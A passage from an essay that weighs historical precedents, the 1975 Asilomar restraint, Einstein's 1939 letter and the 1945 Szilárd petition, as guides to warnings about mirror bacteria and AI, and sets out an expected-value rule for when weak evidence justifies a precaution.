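The task is also different, because the 1975 group let most experiments go ahead under safety rules, whereas the mirror-life group wants nobody to create one particular thing. In some ways this is easier. The Carnegie Endowment says mirror bacteria seem to have few potential benefits, so scientists would give up little by not making them. But restraint is easy while the work is impossible anyway. Sebastian Oehm, a co-author of the warning, told BBC Science Focus that scientists have neither the ingredients nor the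 recipe. Restraint will be tested only if they get both, and it may then have to last indefinitely. If there were a 1% chance each year that somebody would break the agreement, the chance of it lasting 50 years would be only 61%.

One case can't show whether low benefits usually make restraint easier, or how likely this effort is to succeed. But researchers could test some of the proposed policies directly, such as having companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA screen their orders. Inspectors could place disguised orders and count how many the companies caught, which would reveal more about the policy than any comparison with 1975.

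If the effort to stop anyone from making mirror bacteria succeeds, critics may eventually call the warning a false alarm, because nobody will have seen what the bacteria would do. Scientists can test how immune cells respond to individual mirror molecules, but this would not show how a whole organism behaves outdoors. Evidence about the ozone layer was easier to get because manufacturers had already released the chemicals that damage it.

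### Einstein's letter and warnings about AI

Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) uses an older warning to discuss AI. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mainly by Szilárd, telling President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and hinting that Germany was interested in one. The essay describes how the letter led to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It then lists three traits of an effective warning about technology: it presents the threat as urgent and neglected, says the threat crosses borders, and comes from people with special knowledge, who are often building the technology themselves.

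Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt shows that a few scientists can get a government's attention before a danger is visible to anyone else. It is weaker evidence that such a warning caused the large effort that followed. The government first set up a committee, which got $6,000 for experiments. The project grew enormous only after a British report concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. The letter may have started the process, but a historian would need to trace how much it contributed to the later decisions.

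One letter can't show that the three traits usually make warnings effective. In July 1945, Szilárd and 69 other scientists on the project signed a petition urging President Truman not to use the bomb against Japan without first announcing the surrender terms and giving Japan a chance to accept them. The petition had all three traits, since it was urgent, concerned the whole world, and came from people who had helped develop the bomb, but it had no effect. The essay acknowledges that people ignore many warnings and suggests that the number of warnings has made them numb, but it doesn't check whether the ignored ones had the same traits. Warnings about AI from people who build it have all three, so we can't use the traits to predict whether governments will respond adequately.

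In a 2026 Times of Israel blog post, Yashwant Singh draws a different lesson from the same letter. He argues that it worked because of its circumstances, including a clearly defined technology with a specific danger, and that AI lacks such conditions. His explanation is plausible, and the 1945 petition suggests that circumstances matter. But the 1939 letter had both the traits and the favorable circumstances, so we can't tell from it which mattered more.

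Einstein's letter to Roosevelt is also an odd model of success. The feared disaster was a German bomb, but Germany never made a sustained attempt to build one. The response to the letter produced the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Einstein deeply regretted signing it. The essay concludes that a warning can set off a race to build what people fear. This is the best supported of its lessons, because one example is enough to show that something can happen.

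### When weak evidence is enough to act

People often have to decide before anyone can collect better evidence. A precaution is worth taking if

p × r × L > C,

where p is the chance of disaster without it, r is the share of that chance it removes, L is the harm the disaster would do, and C is the cost of the precaution, including any harm it causes. A past success mainly affects r, by suggesting how well a similar precaution might work now.

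Suppose the disaster has a 5% chance of happening and would do 1,000 times as much harm as the precaution costs. If the precedent is a good guide and the precaution would halve the risk, the expected benefit is 25 times the cost. If the precedent is a poor guide and the precaution would remove only 5% of the risk, the expected benefit is still 2.5 times the cost. The precaution is worth taking in both cases, so we don't need to settle the argument about the precedent first.

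If the precaution cost ten times as much, its benefit would be 2.5 times its cost with a good precedent but only a quarter of its cost with a poor one. Whether the precaution was worth taking would then depend on the quality of the precedent. Arguments from past successes therefore need the most scrutiny when people use them to support expensive policies.

The formula makes almost any precaution seem worthwhile if someone claims that the disaster would be bad enough, even when there is hardly any evidence of the danger. There has to be independent reason to think that p is not negligible and that the precaution would help at all. Precautions can also do harm, as the swine flu vaccine did. Green and Armstrong were right to ask what harm past precautions had done, although their scores are unreliable.

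It also matters which mistakes people can undo. If scientists hold off making mirror bacteria and later learn that the bacteria would have been safe, they will have lost some time and a little knowledge. If they make them and the warning proves correct, the damage may be irreversible. *Biological risk from the mirror world* acknowledges that the threat is only a prediction, but argues that vaccines and engineered crops could protect only chosen species, while the rest of the natural world would change permanently. Banning useful mirror molecules would be a greater loss, because researchers hope to make longer-lasting drugs from them, but The Straits Times recommends continuing to allow these molecules.

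The case for banning the creation of mirror bacteria depends on what biologists know about mirror molecules and on how little anyone would lose by waiting. A supporter of the ban can therefore admit that the scientists at Asilomar in 1975 may have been guarding against a danger that hardly existed.
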